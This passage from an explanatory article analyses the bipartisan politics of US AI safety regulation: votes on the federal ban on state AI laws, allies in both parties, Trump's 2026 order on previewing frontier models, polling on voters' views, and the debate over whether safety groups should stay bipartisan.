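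Anthropic's opponents also employed people who had worked for Democrats. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, worked in Bill Clinton's White House, and Josh Vlasto of Leading the Future worked for Chuck Schumer. Companies hire former officials from both parties because they need to talk to both. The Horizon Institute's fellows in Congress also worked for both parties.

### Votes and allies in both parties

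There are few recorded votes on AI, and some mostly reflect members' views on other issues. In May 2025, the House passed Trump's budget bill, which included the ten-year ban on state AI laws, by 215 votes to 214, with no Democrats in favor. The ban was a small part of the bill, and members could not vote on it separately. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted for the bill and said afterwards that she had not known about the ban and would have opposed it. When the Senate voted on the ban separately, all but one senator voted to remove it.

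Seventeen Republican governors opposed the ban on state AI laws, and several other Republicans have gone further. In September 2025, Josh Hawley of Missouri and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed a law that would require developers to submit advanced AI systems to federal testing before release. This was stricter than anything Anthropic was asking for at the time. The next month, Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agreed it could be done safely and the public supported it.

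Not all of these allies worry about catastrophe, so they may split on later votes. Blackburn fought the ban mainly to protect musicians and children, and Public First Action later ran an advertisement praising her work on children's online safety, according to the encyclopaedia entry *Public First Action*.

Democrats have been among the most effective opponents of safety bills. Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 after Nancy Pelosi and eight other House Democrats spoke against it, and Kathy Hochul insisted on weakening New York's RAISE Act before she signed it. The California Assembly passed SB 1047 with about 49 votes when Democrats held 62 of its 80 seats, so at least a dozen Democrats did not vote for it.

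The policy looks Democratic in one respect, which is where it has become law. California, New York and Illinois, the three states with laws on the most advanced AI models, all had Democratic legislatures and governors. In Utah, the White House pressed a Republican legislator to drop his AI transparency bill. Republicans may therefore support such rules but be unable to pass them, at least while a Republican president objects.

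Trump's policy has also moved. He cancelled Biden's AI order on his first day back in office. In June 2026 he signed an order that set up a voluntary system for companies to show the government frontier models up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days, but Trump withdrew it after David Sacks raised the industry's objections. Gizmodo reported that the final order ruled out any mandatory licence. The order was much weaker than the testing Hawley wanted, but in signing it Trump accepted the safety groups' view that the government should see powerful models before the public does.

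### What voters and effective altruists think

In April and May 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 American adults whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development, or speed up development even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty percent chose to keep the rules, including large majorities of both Democrats (88%) and Republicans (79%).

The question combined data security with safety, so someone worried only about stolen passwords would have chosen the same answer as someone worried about extinction. It also did not cover who should write the rules, the issue Congress and the states were fighting over.

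In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 adults, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. Republicans had been more concerned than Democrats in Pew's surveys from 2021 to 2023. The change could mean that Republicans have grown more comfortable with AI under a president who promotes it, or that Democrats have come to associate it with Trump and his allies in the industry. In another Pew survey that spring, 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, probably because Republicans controlled the government.

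These polls show that in 2025 a politician of either party could support AI safety rules without defying most of the party's voters. They all came before the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and the 2026 campaign, so they cannot show whether those events made opinion more partisan.

Effective altruists are far less typical of the country. In the movement's own 2019 survey, 72% of respondents placed themselves on the left or centre left and about 3% on the right or centre right. The survey is now seven years old, and its respondents were volunteers from many countries, many of whom do not work on AI, but the imbalance is too large to be due to these limits alone. The White House accurately described the movement's members as left-leaning, but most people who want AI regulated have never belonged to it.

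### Should the movement stay bipartisan?

People who want AI regulated disagree about how to deal with this imbalance. Gage describes safety groups as believing that "both parties have to own the issue", while the populist groups want it to belong to the Democrats.

One reason for safety groups to work with both parties is that most laws need 60 votes in the Senate, and the Democrats will be well short of that even after their gains in November. Trump can also veto bills until January 2029. Safety groups also need Republican allies for protection, if Leicht was right that having none made them an easy target for Sacks. If they joined the Democrats, they would make that problem permanent, and the next Republican government could undo their work as quickly as Trump undid Biden's order.

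Those who favour siding with Democrats can point to the election, in which most of the Republicans Public First backed lost and Democrats won control of both houses of Congress from January 2027. Money spent on a defeated Republican might have helped elect a Democrat who would have voted for the same bill. A party may also find it easier to use voters' anger at AI companies if it can blame the other party for protecting those companies.

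Critics also object to Public First's choice of Republicans. One Thousand Means, a newsletter, argued in a comment on Transformer's report about the network's donors that the group was funding "MAGA conservatives with no real commitments to AI Safety" against more moderate Republicans. It also said the group was driving away possible allies on the left by spending in hard-fought Democratic primaries. The complaint about Republicans matters if it is right, because a bipartisan strategy works only if the politicians it helps later vote for safeguards. Congress has not yet held enough votes on AI safety to test whether they do.

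The case for bipartisanship is stronger than the case against it as long as the aim is a lasting federal law. But the movement's donors make bipartisanship harder to practice. Even if Public First spends millions on Republicans, Republican senators can still see in public records that Anthropic's staff have donated to no Republican candidates.
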